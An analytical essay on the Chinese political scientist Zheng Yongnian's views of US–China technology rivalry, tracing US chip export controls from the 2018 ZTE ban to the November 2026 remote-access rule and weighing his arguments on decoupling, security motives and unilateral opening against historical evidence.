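# Zheng Yongnian on US–China technology rivalry, decoupling and chip export controls

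## Zheng Yongnian and the dispute over chips

Zheng Yongnian is a Chinese political scientist who has written and spoken since at least 2018 about the technology conflict between the United States and China. Much of that conflict concerns export controls, government rules that ban or require a license for the sale of specified goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. The United States uses them to keep the most capable computer chips, and the machines for making them, away from Chinese companies. Zheng sees the controls as an attempt to stop China's technological rise, and he advises the Chinese government to open further to the West even where the West does not reciprocate. He concedes that many people in China hold a rival view, that the country can develop every technology it needs by itself.

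### Career and audience

Zheng studied at Peking University from 1981 to 1988 and at Princeton, where he earned his doctorate, from 1990 to 1995. He then spent more than twenty years outside China, according to the profile in Sinification's newsletter piece *Sinicising AI*. He became a researcher at the East Asian Institute in Singapore in 1996 and research director of the China Policy Institute at Nottingham in 2005, then returned to Singapore to direct the East Asian Institute from 2008 to 2019. He now holds a chair at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, where he founded and runs the Institute for International Affairs. He therefore wrote about the first round of the technology dispute from Singapore and has commented on the later rounds from a mainland campus.

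Newspapers often call Zheng Yongnian an adviser to the Chinese leadership. In May 2024, William Zheng, in *Mainland China adviser calls for ‘unilateral opening up’ to Taiwan*, called him a "noted policy adviser", citing his appearance in 2020 at a symposium on economic and social policy chaired by President Xi Jinping. Xi had convened the meeting to collect views on the coming five-year plan, according to the translators' introduction to *Xi Jinping Speech at the Symposium of Experts* (Xi, 2020). Such an invitation is good evidence of standing but rather weak evidence of influence over any particular decision. The one formal advisory post mentioned in William Zheng's report is in Hong Kong, on the expert group of the Chief Executive's Policy Unit, which dates from May 2023.

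The head of Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office and the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province both heard Zheng Yongnian speak at the seminar William Zheng reported on, though this doesn't show that they follow his advice. Zheng Yongnian also has a wide public audience. *Zheng Yongnian on Openness, Market of ideas, and Scientific Innovation*, a translation with commentary from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, ranks him among the country's highest-profile commentators.

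### Chips and the firms that make them

Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times on thousands of chips working in parallel. Most of these chips are graphics processors, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. Running the finished model takes the same kind of hardware. A developer with fewer or slower chips trains smaller models or waits longer for them, and can serve fewer customers. People in the field call this processing capacity "compute".

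A handful of firms dominate several steps in making such a chip. An advanced processor contains tens of billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to place by hand, so they rely on specialised design software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of it. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a separate manufacturer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, locates the production of logic chips (the kind that calculate) in Taiwan, South Korea and now Japan. American firms are strong in the tools that the factories buy.

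The hardest of those tools to replace is the lithography machine. It projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and the shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines it can print in one pass. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. A factory without EUV can still print lines fine enough for some advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine, but each extra pass makes production slower and more expensive and adds another chance of error.

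A chokepoint is a technology controlled by so few suppliers that denying it to a rival halts the rival's production. Chinese writers speak of being "held by the neck". In an interview published in English as Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, lists chip design, fabrication, software tools and high-bandwidth memory among the points where the Biden administration applied pressure. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

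### US controls from 2018 to late 2026

On 16 April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, from buying American technology, including the chips central to its products, for seven years. Farrell, Huang and Newman (2018), in *Trump doesn’t like China’s economic nationalism*, observed that the news drew little notice in the United States but was received in China as an earthquake. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave a narrow official reason, saying that ZTE had broken a settlement over its sales to Iran and North Korea (Chandler, 2018, *The U.S.-China Face-off*). Washington lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay a further $1 billion.

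In November 2018, after the ban on ZTE had ended, Zhao and Yin, two researchers at Zheng's institute in Singapore, wrote in an institute brief, *Technology as a Battle Ground* (2018), that the ZTE case had made many Chinese aware of how far they depended on American suppliers.

Huawei, a larger company in the same business, came next. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled American goods without a licence. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, which cut off Huawei's supply from TSMC. In Cai's account, the first Trump administration targeted particular firms and transactions throughout.

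The October 2022 rules applied to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, required licences to send advanced computing chips to China and to send equipment to Chinese factories above certain technical levels. For logic chips, the threshold was the 16/14-nanometre generation. Triolo, who thinks the controls have grown far too broad, objects that nobody in the industry considered that generation advanced even then, since the leading makers had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres.

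Much of the later rulemaking fixed gaps in the 2022 controls. Nvidia designed a slower chip for Chinese buyers that stayed within the 2022 limits, and in October 2023 BIS changed the limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the new package as closing loopholes in the old one. Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing equipment.

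Since 2025 Washington has both tightened and loosened the policy. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered, worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. On the same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could itself break American law. Washington also stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

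A larger concession took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200, but it would now judge each application on its merits if the seller met certain conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists these conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply within the United States, testing by an American third party, and safeguards against remote use by others. Chips qualify if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory speed is also under a set limit. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H200's TPP is about 15,800.

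Very few chips were exported as a result. Triolo found that BIS had approved no exports of this class by late February. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Chinese companies could also use such chips by renting them in somebody else's data centre abroad. BIS first issued guidance, on 31 May 2026, that sellers need a licence even for a buyer outside China if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China (summarised in Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). In November it addressed renting with a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS 2026), which came into force on 19 November.

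The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will serve certain data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the rule covers data centres providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, or in China or any other place on the American arms-embargo list. That threshold equals about 760 H200 chips, a small cluster by present standards. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will end up elsewhere, sales of these chips to those countries now need licences too, except when the buyer is American-owned. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale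 of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim, which is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

How much the earlier rules had kept out is disputed. On 4 December 2026 the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Their estimate does not contradict Kessler, who was speaking of permitted H200 exports. The analysts also expect Congress to legislate further.

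### The texts, and what each can show

Readers have to piece together Zheng's view of these events from an essay, talks, journal articles, interviews and press reports, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

The simplest case is the essay *China and the U.S.*, which Zheng wrote in English in 2018 for The WorldPost, a joint venture of the Berggruen Institute and The Washington Post. It is complete and addressed to Western readers, so it is good evidence of how he presented China's position abroad at the start of the dispute. It discusses tariffs and the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan, and was written four years before the United States restricted advanced chips for China as a whole.

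Zheng gave talks to Chinese audiences in 2021 and 2022. His talk at the Greater Bay Area Science Forum on 8 December 2022, two months after the October rules, deals directly with technological self-reliance. An institute that he heads published an article based on the speech. Pekingnology then translated the article, left out its second half, on the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangdong, and chose which sentences to emphasise. The English text can therefore establish his argument, but some of the exact wording may be an editor's or the translator's. His journal articles of 2022 and 2023 are better sources for definitions and extended reasoning, though they date quickly when the rules change every few months.

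Chips hardly came up when two South China Morning Post reporters interviewed Zheng in September 2025. The reporters chose the questions and asked mostly about the social sciences and AI, so this is weak evidence that he had lost interest in chips. The editor also wrote the list of key points that opens the version in Sinification.

*Why China-US Decoupling is Unworkable* (Zhou, 2026) is a translation of an interview that Zheng gave just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Decoupling means cutting trade, investment, research and supply links between two economies, in some sectors or in all. Zheng's own remark about high technology is milder than the title. He said that complete decoupling there is "difficult to achieve". The timing probably also influenced what he said, since the eve of a summit is a poor moment for a Chinese scholar to dwell on quarrels.

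Press reports give the date and audience of Zheng Yongnian's remarks, along with a few sentences that a journalist found newsworthy. Searching them by phrase can mislead, because the same phrase may refer to different policies. Zheng Yongnian uses "unilateral opening" to mean opening China's markets and exchanges to the West without waiting for the same in return, but in William Zheng's 2024 report it means opening the mainland's borders to all Taiwanese.

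### Official slogans and Zheng's use of them

Zheng began the December 2022 talk with the "Chinese path to modernization", a central theme of the Communist Party congress two months earlier. According to Pekingnology's translator, a new slogan like this has no settled meaning, so a shrewd public intellectual embraces it early and offers a personal "understanding" of it, hoping to influence what it will come to mean.

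In its histories, the Party credits the revolution's victory to three "magic weapons": the united front, armed struggle and the Party's leadership. Zheng said in the talk that modernization also needs three magic weapons, reform, openness and innovation, and that openness is the most important. He also proposed adding the centenary of reform and opening up to the two on the official calendar, those of the Party and the People's Republic.

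The translator warns that readers who see the familiar phrases tend to dismiss the whole text as propaganda. The phrases do reveal little about Zheng, since almost any speaker at such a forum would use them. His own opinions appear where he went beyond the slogan. He described two schools of thought on self-reliance, sided with the one that favours openness, and accused some people in the other camp of deliberately stirring up populist nationalism.

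This way of reading can go too far. The translator plainly likes Zheng, and if every official phrase counts as cover, no text could show that Zheng agrees with the Party. He may well mean much of what he repeats. In his August 2020 speech, Xi called for less dependence on foreign markets but also insisted that China would keep opening up, so a speaker who stresses openness is drawing on one half of the official line. Zheng is also sometimes direct. In the English essay he called China's propaganda machine "outdated and at times troubling", and in 2025, by then in Shenzhen, he said that universities claiming to have built an independent Chinese system of knowledge were talking to themselves.

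His emphasis also differs between audiences. In 2018 he told Western readers that technology bans tend to backfire against a capable country, citing China's crewed spaceflight and supercomputers. At the Chinese forum in 2022 he stressed how much China had lost by developing technology in isolation. The two points are compatible, but reading only one of the texts would give a lopsided idea of his views. Because the October 2022 controls came between them, we can't tell from these two texts whether his emphasis changed because of the audience or because of events.

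## The case from US policy: controls, alliances and decoupling

Zheng sees US tariffs, bans and alliances since 2018 as a single effort to hold China back. He infers from them what the US government wants and how far the two economies will decouple.

### Fear of losing dominance

In his 2018 essay for Western readers, Zheng argued that beneath the dispute over tariffs and market access lay an American fear of losing dominance in the technologies of the future. The United States would therefore remain dissatisfied even if China opened its markets as Washington wished. China was convinced that its national revival would stall unless its industry moved up to higher-value goods. He presented "Made in China 2025" as the latest step in a transition that Deng Xiaoping had begun decades earlier, and blamed nationalist publicity for making it look like a plan of conquest.

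Zheng argued that technology bans on a capable country usually backfire, and he cited three cases. Western exclusion had forced China to build its crewed spaceflight programme alone. American bans had prompted the state investment behind its supercomputers, and the embargo on military technology after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 had pushed China to develop its own weapons. Zheng accepted that a zero-sum approach may have hastened the collapse of the Soviet Union, but he called China "an entirely different case", with ample state capital and talent and a huge market.

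His examples rather favour his argument. The state is the main customer for spacecraft, supercomputers and weapons, and it can pay whatever they cost, whereas a chip factory has to make millions of working parts at a price buyers will accept. His examples are also all successes. In the same essay, he lists jet engines and integrated circuits among the fields where China lagged far behind, although the arms embargo had given China a strong reason to build good military engines.

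Other writers have since made similar claims about chips. *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (ChinaFile, September 2022) warned that limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American suppliers and might do little damage to Chinese firms' ability to innovate. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, partly credits American containment with bringing China to the frontier. Whether that is true depends on what Chinese chipmakers and AI developers have achieved under the controls.

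### The "technological cold war"

The earliest dated link between Zheng and this phrase is a headline of 24 April 2018, eight days after the ban on ZTE. The National University of Singapore's news service ran *Prelude to technology cold war and US-China cold war* (2018) above a single sentence on his views, reporting that he expected the trade war to worsen and eventually lead to a cold war between the two countries. That sentence does not mention technology, so the phrase may be an editor's rather than his.

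Zheng's first dated use of the term "technology cold war" in his own words is in a Chinese column, translated as *China's Current Internal and External Risks*, that the website Aisixiang posted on 28 July 2019 (Zheng, 2019). He wrote 技术冷战, the literal Chinese equivalent, rather than the variant 科技冷战. He probably wrote the column about a year earlier, since he describes the trade war as having just begun and China's complaint to the World Trade Organization as recent news.

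Zheng called the technological cold war the core of the trade war and said that its target was "Made in China 2025". He thought Washington wanted to stop China's technological rise, or at least delay its modernisation. He connected this aim to the middle-income trap, in which an economy stops growing before it becomes rich, and the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. Zheng reasoned that a China stuck at middle income would have no influence abroad, so from the American point of view the middle-income trap was the most effective way to avoid the Thucydides trap. China Policy's *how to avoid the Thucydides trap*, an undated English summary, attributes the same argument to him.

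Zheng distinguished this technological cold war from a military one, which he thought American hardliners hoped for and China should try to prevent. The term usually means a contest in which each side restricts the other's access to technology and looks for allies, but Zheng used it for something the United States was doing to China.

Zheng was much less confident in the column than in the English essay. He wrote that China could fight a trade war over farm goods or cars, because other countries could supply them, but could not fight at all in many technical fields, because it lacked the technology. He also warned that if a cold war began, security would come first and the United States would give up the Chinese market.

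### High-technology decoupling and total decoupling

On 31 August 2021, Zheng spoke at a forum on 5G mobile technology in Beijing, and China Daily published excerpts as *Leading technology is open competition* (Zheng, 2021). In them, he said that the Biden administration had gone further than Trump's, and that its China policy was "broader and deeper" than American policy towards the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War. He called decoupling in high technology and high-end manufacturing "almost irreversible" and expected Washington to isolate Chinese companies through exclusive technology alliances. He now traced the bad relations mainly to worsening problems inside the United States, which he had not mentioned in the 2018 essay.

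The Cold War comparison is an exaggeration as a description of 2021. The Western allies had coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a standing committee, CoCom, which kept common lists of forbidden goods. American trade with the Soviet Union was also tiny. In August 2021, Nvidia could still sell its best chips to most Chinese buyers. The comparison is more plausible if it refers to the number of businesses affected. Zheng pointed out in the same talk that China, unlike the Soviet Union, had many private companies and a complete range of industries tied into global supply chains, so restrictions on it disrupted far more trade.

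Zheng was more hopeful in *The third wave of China's open door policy* (Zheng and Li, 2022), an article he wrote with his colleague Li Jie. They argued that the two economies would not decouple entirely as long as China stayed open and the West stayed capitalist. The article appeared on 18 October 2022, eleven days after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China. But Zheng and Li refer to events of late 2020 as happening "at the end of last year", so they must have written much of it in 2021, around the time of the Beijing talk. The article is therefore poor evidence that Zheng became more optimistic between 2021 and 2022.

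Most of the American measures that Zheng and Li list date from Biden's first months in office. The committee that vets foreign investment was checking start-ups for Chinese money. In February 2021 Biden ordered a 100-day review of the supply chains for chips, high-capacity batteries, rare earths and medicines. His administration also put into effect a Trump-era rule, opposed by American business, that lets the Commerce Department ban technology transactions on security grounds. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, recommended ways to compete with China in AI. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted a bill providing up to $100 billion for AI, quantum computing and semiconductors.

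Not all of these measures amount to suppression. A government can review its own supply chains or subsidise its own industry without denying anything to other countries. The measure that best fits the charge was still a proposal at the time. It aimed to keep China several generations behind by blocking sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, a market that American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate.

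Zheng and Li expected Washington to organise this through a technology alliance of democracies. A small group of them would cooperate on AI and advanced communications, partly to reduce their reliance on Huawei's 5G equipment. Zheng and Li called the plan an American "united front", the Chinese Communist Party's term for a broad coalition against an enemy. They proposed that China respond with unilateral opening, which would give Western companies a reason to resist the coalition.

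They offered some evidence that companies wanted to stay. When Tokyo offered Japanese firms money in 2020 to bring production home, only 5% applied. HSBC's Chinese securities business surveyed more than 900 large companies and institutional investors, and nearly two-thirds planned to increase their investment in China in 2021. These figures cover business in general and are weak evidence about advanced chips, where a company may want to sell but be unable to get a licence.

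The two statements are compatible. In Beijing, Zheng was speaking about high technology and high-end manufacturing, while in the article he was writing about the whole economy. Two countries can stop trading advanced chips and still trade cars and soybeans. But on this reading, the claim about total decoupling is modest, since almost any substantial remaining trade would confirm it.

The reason he gives for it is harder to reconcile with his other writing. Zheng and Li relied on Western capital, which they thought would never abandon so large a market. But in the 2019 column he had said that a cold war would make the United States abandon it. If American policy had already gone beyond the Cold War by 2021, the market should no longer have offered China much protection. Zheng could answer that the column was about a military cold war, which hasn't happened. Even then, the market protects only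 the trade that Washington decides is not a security matter.

Americans who oppose total decoupling often support partial decoupling. Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former US ambassador to Moscow, recommends "selective, not total, decoupling" in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026). He estimates that a sharp break would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade, and warns that disentangling the semiconductor industry alone would hurt American firms and Taiwan. If officials think the same way, they are choosing to continue trade in ordinary goods, and that trade is not evidence that capital has defeated them.

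By 2026 Zheng sounded milder. In an interview summarised in China Policy's *Zheng Yongnian on the Thucydides Trap*, he spoke of a "de facto G2" of two superpowers and asked whether they could break the zero-sum logic between them. In the September interview that Zhou translated, he considered complete decoupling difficult even in high technology. This is compatible with his 2021 statement, because a separation can be hard both to complete and to reverse.

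Events since then fit the 2021 statement better than the later tone. Few H200s reached China even after Washington began to permit them. Friendlier relations between Trump and Xi did not prevent tighter controls on chips. Washington announced the rule against renting restricted chips abroad on 16 November 2026. Trump was due in Shenzhen the next day for a summit at which he expected to meet Xi, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

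### Rivals inside and outside the American system

Zheng (2023), in *Strategies for China to Overcome the “Middle Technology Trap”*, compared China with earlier rivals of the United States. He called American pressure on Japan, Germany and France "in-system suppression". Washington limited its pressure on these industrial competitors because they belonged to the Western camp and because Japan also depended on the American security system. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore escaped such pressure because they were too small to threaten the United States. The Soviet Union and China were outside the system and faced "out-of-system suppression", which covers everything. Zheng still considered the pressure on China unprecedented, because China differs from the Soviet Union and its economy has proved more resilient.

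The chip dispute with Japan in the 1980s supports the distinction. In 1986 Washington pressed Tokyo into an agreement on prices and market access, and the next year it put tariffs on some Japanese electronics. It did not try to cut Japanese factories off from American chipmaking tools.

But the distinction also weakens his 2018 account of American motives. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips by the mid-1980s. If fear of losing technological dominance were enough to explain American policy, the United States should have treated Japan much as it has treated China. Zheng says the treatment differed because Japan was part of the American security system. If he is right, security is one cause of the harsher policy towards China, and he can't easily dismiss it as a pretext.

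He has not disowned the argument. In January 2026, IPP, the public policy institute at South China University of Technology, reprinted the article in the quarterly he edits (IPP 2026).

In the same article, Zheng contrasted political thinking with "the logic of technological development itself". Research is expensive, and a company recovers the cost only by selling products. When a new generation of technology arrives, the company can sell the older one abroad and spend the proceeds on the next. Zheng argued that Chinese buyers have therefore helped pay for American progress, and that the American politicians who accuse China of theft are motivated by ideology. He and Li had drawn a similar contrast in foreign policy, advising China to answer America's political and ideological methods with markets and capital.

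He returned to the interests of business in September 2026, when an interviewer asked about the rivalry between Nvidia, which favours openly available AI models, and OpenAI, which keeps its models closed. In *Great Powers Don't Fall* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), he replied that American interests are diverse and that capital "has never been a monolith". Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips to stay within the limits on sales to China, which is a good example of the commercial logic he means.

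That logic applies mainly to older products. Zheng wrote in 2023 that the United States and the West had never exported their most advanced technology to China and never would, and he attributed the fear of competitors to both capital and governments. Companies and officials may therefore want the same thing when it comes to the most advanced technology. When they disagree, officials can win, since Nvidia complied with each new export limit.

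### ASML and the allied controls

Zheng and Li argued that a complete embargo is hard to achieve in high technology. Their best example was the Dutch company ASML, which said in October 2020 that it could sell DUV lithography machines to China without American approval. They conceded, however, that Huawei was more desperate for EUV machines.

Zheng and Li's example is now largely out of date, because the alliance they described as an American plan has since closed much of the gap they used to argue against it. In July 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which project light through a film of water to print finer patterns. The Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models a year later, and to some measuring and inspection equipment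 in April 2025.

The controls fell short of a full embargo. The Dutch rules still allowed sales of less advanced DUV machines, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. Both governments also make their own licensing decisions, so even with similar rules they may approve orders that Washington would refuse. In *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, published in translation by CSIS, two Chinese economists expect disagreements with allies over speed and scope to hamper American policy, along with business interests and party politics at home. They advise Beijing to improve its relations with those allies, which is close to Zheng's advice.

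Washington doesn't always wait for other governments to agree. Its November 2026 rule covers chips bound for five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, whether or not those countries adopt their own controls. This works for chips because the United States claims authority over them wherever they go, but it is harder with a Dutch machine that contains few American parts.

### The American security case

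American officials describe their aims differently than Zheng does. When the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it said China used them to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Chips sold to civilian companies can also have military uses, so on this view a ban on sales to the army alone would achieve little. The department gave a narrower reason for the November 2026 rule, which was the risk of diversion to China.

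Security officials had already worried for years about Chinese companies stealing intellectual property and data, according to GZERO Media's *US-China tech "Cold War" is on*. The first Trump administration went further and treated China's technology policy itself as a danger to economic and national security. WITA's *Seizing Core Technologies* reports that the administration put a 25% tariff on 1,300 products that stood to benefit from "Made in China 2025".

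Some official statements support Zheng. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, including advanced chips, and had to keep as large a lead as possible. In practice that is very hard to distinguish from slowing China down, which GZERO Media concluded the administration was intent on doing. Whether Washington wants the lead for military safety or for its own sake remains in dispute.

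Zheng mostly treats the security argument as an excuse. He and Li wrote of measures taken "in the name of protecting national security" and of "so-called national security threats". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made a similar charge in November 2026, when he accused Washington of repeatedly stretching the definition of national security, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. To support the claim that security is an excuse, Zheng would have to show that the controlled goods have little military use or that US officials do not believe their own case. He does not try to show either in the 2018 essay, the 2019 column or the article with Li.

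In the essay he did defend China's intentions, which he called "non-offensive". A military planner will reply that intentions can change while the capability remains. His example of the weapons China developed after 1989 may show that the embargo failed, but it also reminds an American reader what the embargo was for. In 2023 he acknowledged that the United States and some other Western countries see China as a threat to their national security and their economies, but he treated this as a reaction to China's rapid rise and did not ask whether it was justified.

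Triolo's objection that the 2022 rules covered chips that were not advanced challenges the security case more directly, because even if some chips matter to an army, these may not.

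## The case from history: why China should stay open

Zheng argues that China should keep its market open to American companies even if Washington is determined to keep advanced technology from China. In the 2021 talk that China Daily excerpted, he said that American containment should strengthen China's resolve to open up. He made the argument most fully in December 2022, at the science forum in the Greater Bay Area, and based it mostly on history.

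### The argument of the 2022 talk

Zheng argues that innovation needs foreign ideas, talent and markets. New ideas come from debate among people of different civilisations and ideologies, which he calls a "market of ideas". A country that recruits scientists worldwide has more talent than one that relies on its own. And a country can keep paying for research only if it can sell the results widely.

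Zheng said that the West had produced most of the basic discoveries and original inventions of modern times. If China responded to American restrictions by closing, it would therefore harm itself by cutting itself off from the frontier of science and technology. This is a good reason for China not to add barriers of its own, but it doesn't settle whether removing Chinese barriers would reduce the American ones.

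In the version that Pekingnology translated, Zheng compared the world's technology to a single mountain. All civilisations, including the Chinese and Arab ones, have added to it. The West controlled it for a long time, and the United States has held it since the Second World War. China began to climb it with the reforms after 1978. In Zheng's comparison, a "chokehold" is an American barrier that stops China from climbing higher, and "decoupling" is an attempt to drive China down the mountain or off it. Zheng wants China to stay, to insist that the mountain belongs to the world, and to contribute so much that nobody can do without China.

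He thinks a second mountain is possible in theory but not in practice, and cites the Soviet Union as proof. The mountain image fits published science, which anyone can read, better than it fits lithography machines, whose makers can refuse to sell them even to people who fully understand the physics.

### Ming China, the Soviet Union and the United States

Zheng's first example is China itself. Chinese technology led the world under the Tang and Song dynasties, but the Ming and Qing rulers closed the country, and China missed the Industrial Revolution. Zheng and Li also cite Admiral Zheng He, whose fleets reached East Africa between 1405 and 1433, before the court ended the voyages and banned private seafaring.

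This history was politically contentious in 2022. A team at the Chinese Academy of History had just argued in an official journal that the two dynasties had practised "self-restriction" to keep colonisers out, while conceding that the policy was highly conservative. Zheng replied that September in an article translated in Pekingnology's *Zheng Yongnian highlights "no reason to change opening-up policy"*. He warned that China might close its door again if people came to see seclusion as a respectable doctrine.

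The closure was never complete. The Ming court relaxed its ban on private sea trade in 1567, and under the Qing, Europeans bought huge amounts of tea and silk at Canton. Economic historians also attribute Britain's early lead to its cheap coal, high wages and colonies, which a more open China would still have lacked. Zheng and Li acknowledge that the question has no single answer and call seclusion one of the most critical factors, but Zheng left out that caution in the talk.

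His second case is the Soviet Union, which mobilised the whole state for science and did very well at first, especially in weapons. But it had no market of ideas, and it could sell its technology only to its allies and a few developing countries such as Vietnam and India. Zheng concluded that the Soviet Union had defeated itself.

Closure was only one cause of the Soviet collapse. Central planning gave factory managers little reason to innovate, the military consumed a large share of output, the price of oil fell by about half in 1986, and nationalist movements pulled the republics apart. The Western embargo also caused some of the country's isolation. The Soviet state broke up while Gorbachev was opening it, so a Chinese conservative could draw the opposite lesson from Zheng's. Zheng is also inconsistent about the American role. In 2018 he conceded that American pressure may have hastened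 the collapse, and later in the 2022 talk he said that the United States had used foreign talent to "finally defeat" its rival. His narrower point, that the Soviet Union could match the West in weapons but failed to supply its people with ordinary goods, holds up better.

The United States is Zheng's example of success. It paid little attention to basic research before the Second World War, and Einstein and other European scientists helped change that. During the Cold War it recruited people from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Zheng said it now competes with China partly with Chinese talent, because most of the Chinese who studied there have stayed.

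This is good evidence about people but not much evidence about trade. American industry grew up behind high tariffs in the nineteenth century. Zheng answered this objection in his September 2022 article. He wrote that countries that protected their industries were still trying to learn from Britain, and that they sheltered local companies in order to open up more effectively later. That is reasonable, but it makes "openness" a very broad term. A government could restrict imports and favour its own chipmakers for years and still count as open, provided it kept learning from abroad.

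### The price of the bomb

Zheng told his audience that "two bombs and one satellite", the weapons programme many Chinese remember as a triumph of self-reliance, had been painful and expensive. The Soviet Union helped China with aircraft, missiles and nuclear technology from about 1954. After the two countries fell out, China went through what he called an "extraordinarily long and lonely exploration". Even then, China relied on scientists trained in the West, above all the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen.

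Qian's career also supports a different lesson, that a country can lose talented scientists to a rival by shutting them out. He was working in California when the American authorities, who suspected him of communism, took away his security clearance in 1950. They then kept him from leaving for five years. He went to China in 1955 as a result and became its leading missile scientist.

Zheng claimed in 2018 that foreign bans had spurred China's successes in spaceflight, supercomputers and weapons. This doesn't contradict the 2022 talk, because isolation can produce a particular technology and still cost far too much. But the two claims support different policies. A nationalist can accept everything Zheng says about the cost of the bomb, believe the bomb was worth it, and still want to make every chip at home.

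China also had little choice but to work alone after Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960. The difficulty of working alone is a reason not to choose isolation, but it doesn't help a country decide what to do once its supplier has stopped selling.

### The third opening

Zheng and Li divide China's modern history into three openings. Britain forced the first in the Opium Wars. The second, which China began by choice in the late 1970s, made it much richer. The third, now under way, is supposed to stop China "being scolded", by which they mean Western complaints that it breaks the rules of trade, investment and human rights. They think the scolding will continue as long as others write those rules, so China has to compete to write them.

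They also want this opening to be unilateral rather than reciprocal, so that China would admit another country's goods, companies and people even if that country did not do the same. Zheng and Li expect a market with 400 million middle-class consumers to attract foreign capital, and technology to follow the capital. They point out that China received $163 billion of foreign direct investment in 2020, more than any other country. According to China's Commerce Ministry, however, such investment fell in 2023 and fell again, by about 27%, in 2024. Slow growth at home was part of the reason, but the size of the market was evidently not enough to prevent the decline.

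Zheng and Li's historical precedent is the British Empire, which they say defeated Napoleon's blockade by opening unilaterally. They cite no source for this, and the dates do not fit. Napoleon closed the ports of Europe to British goods in 1806. Britain replied in 1807 by making neutral ships call at British ports and pay duties before trading with French-controlled ones. It got through the blockade thanks to its navy, smugglers and new customers in Latin America. The closest match to what Zheng and Li describe is that Britain licensed some trade with the enemy, but in 1815 it heavily restricted grain imports. Historians usually date its turn to free trade to the 1840s, when Parliament repealed those restrictions without waiting for other countries to do the same.

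The 1840s would make a better precedent for unilateral opening, though Britain was then the leading industrial power and nobody was denying it technology. Britain itself restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but those controls failed to keep the technology in the country. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice, memorised the design of a spinning mill and took it to the United States in 1789. This supports Zheng's faith in the movement of people, although a modern chip factory is too complex for one person to memorise.

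Zheng and Li made five recommendations:

1. China should unify its domestic rules, which differ between provinces and even between industrial parks in the same district. Industry associations should write some of them, as they do in the West.
2. It should work to reform international rules and create new ones, taking account of other countries' interests.
3. It should improve its own governance so that it can admit foreign companies it now keeps out. Their main example is American internet companies, which they think China will eventually have to let in under Chinese rules on content.
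4. Cities, provinces and social groups should build their own links abroad, because the West is not united.
5. Beijing should seek to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement with demanding standards, and revive talks with Washington on an investment treaty.

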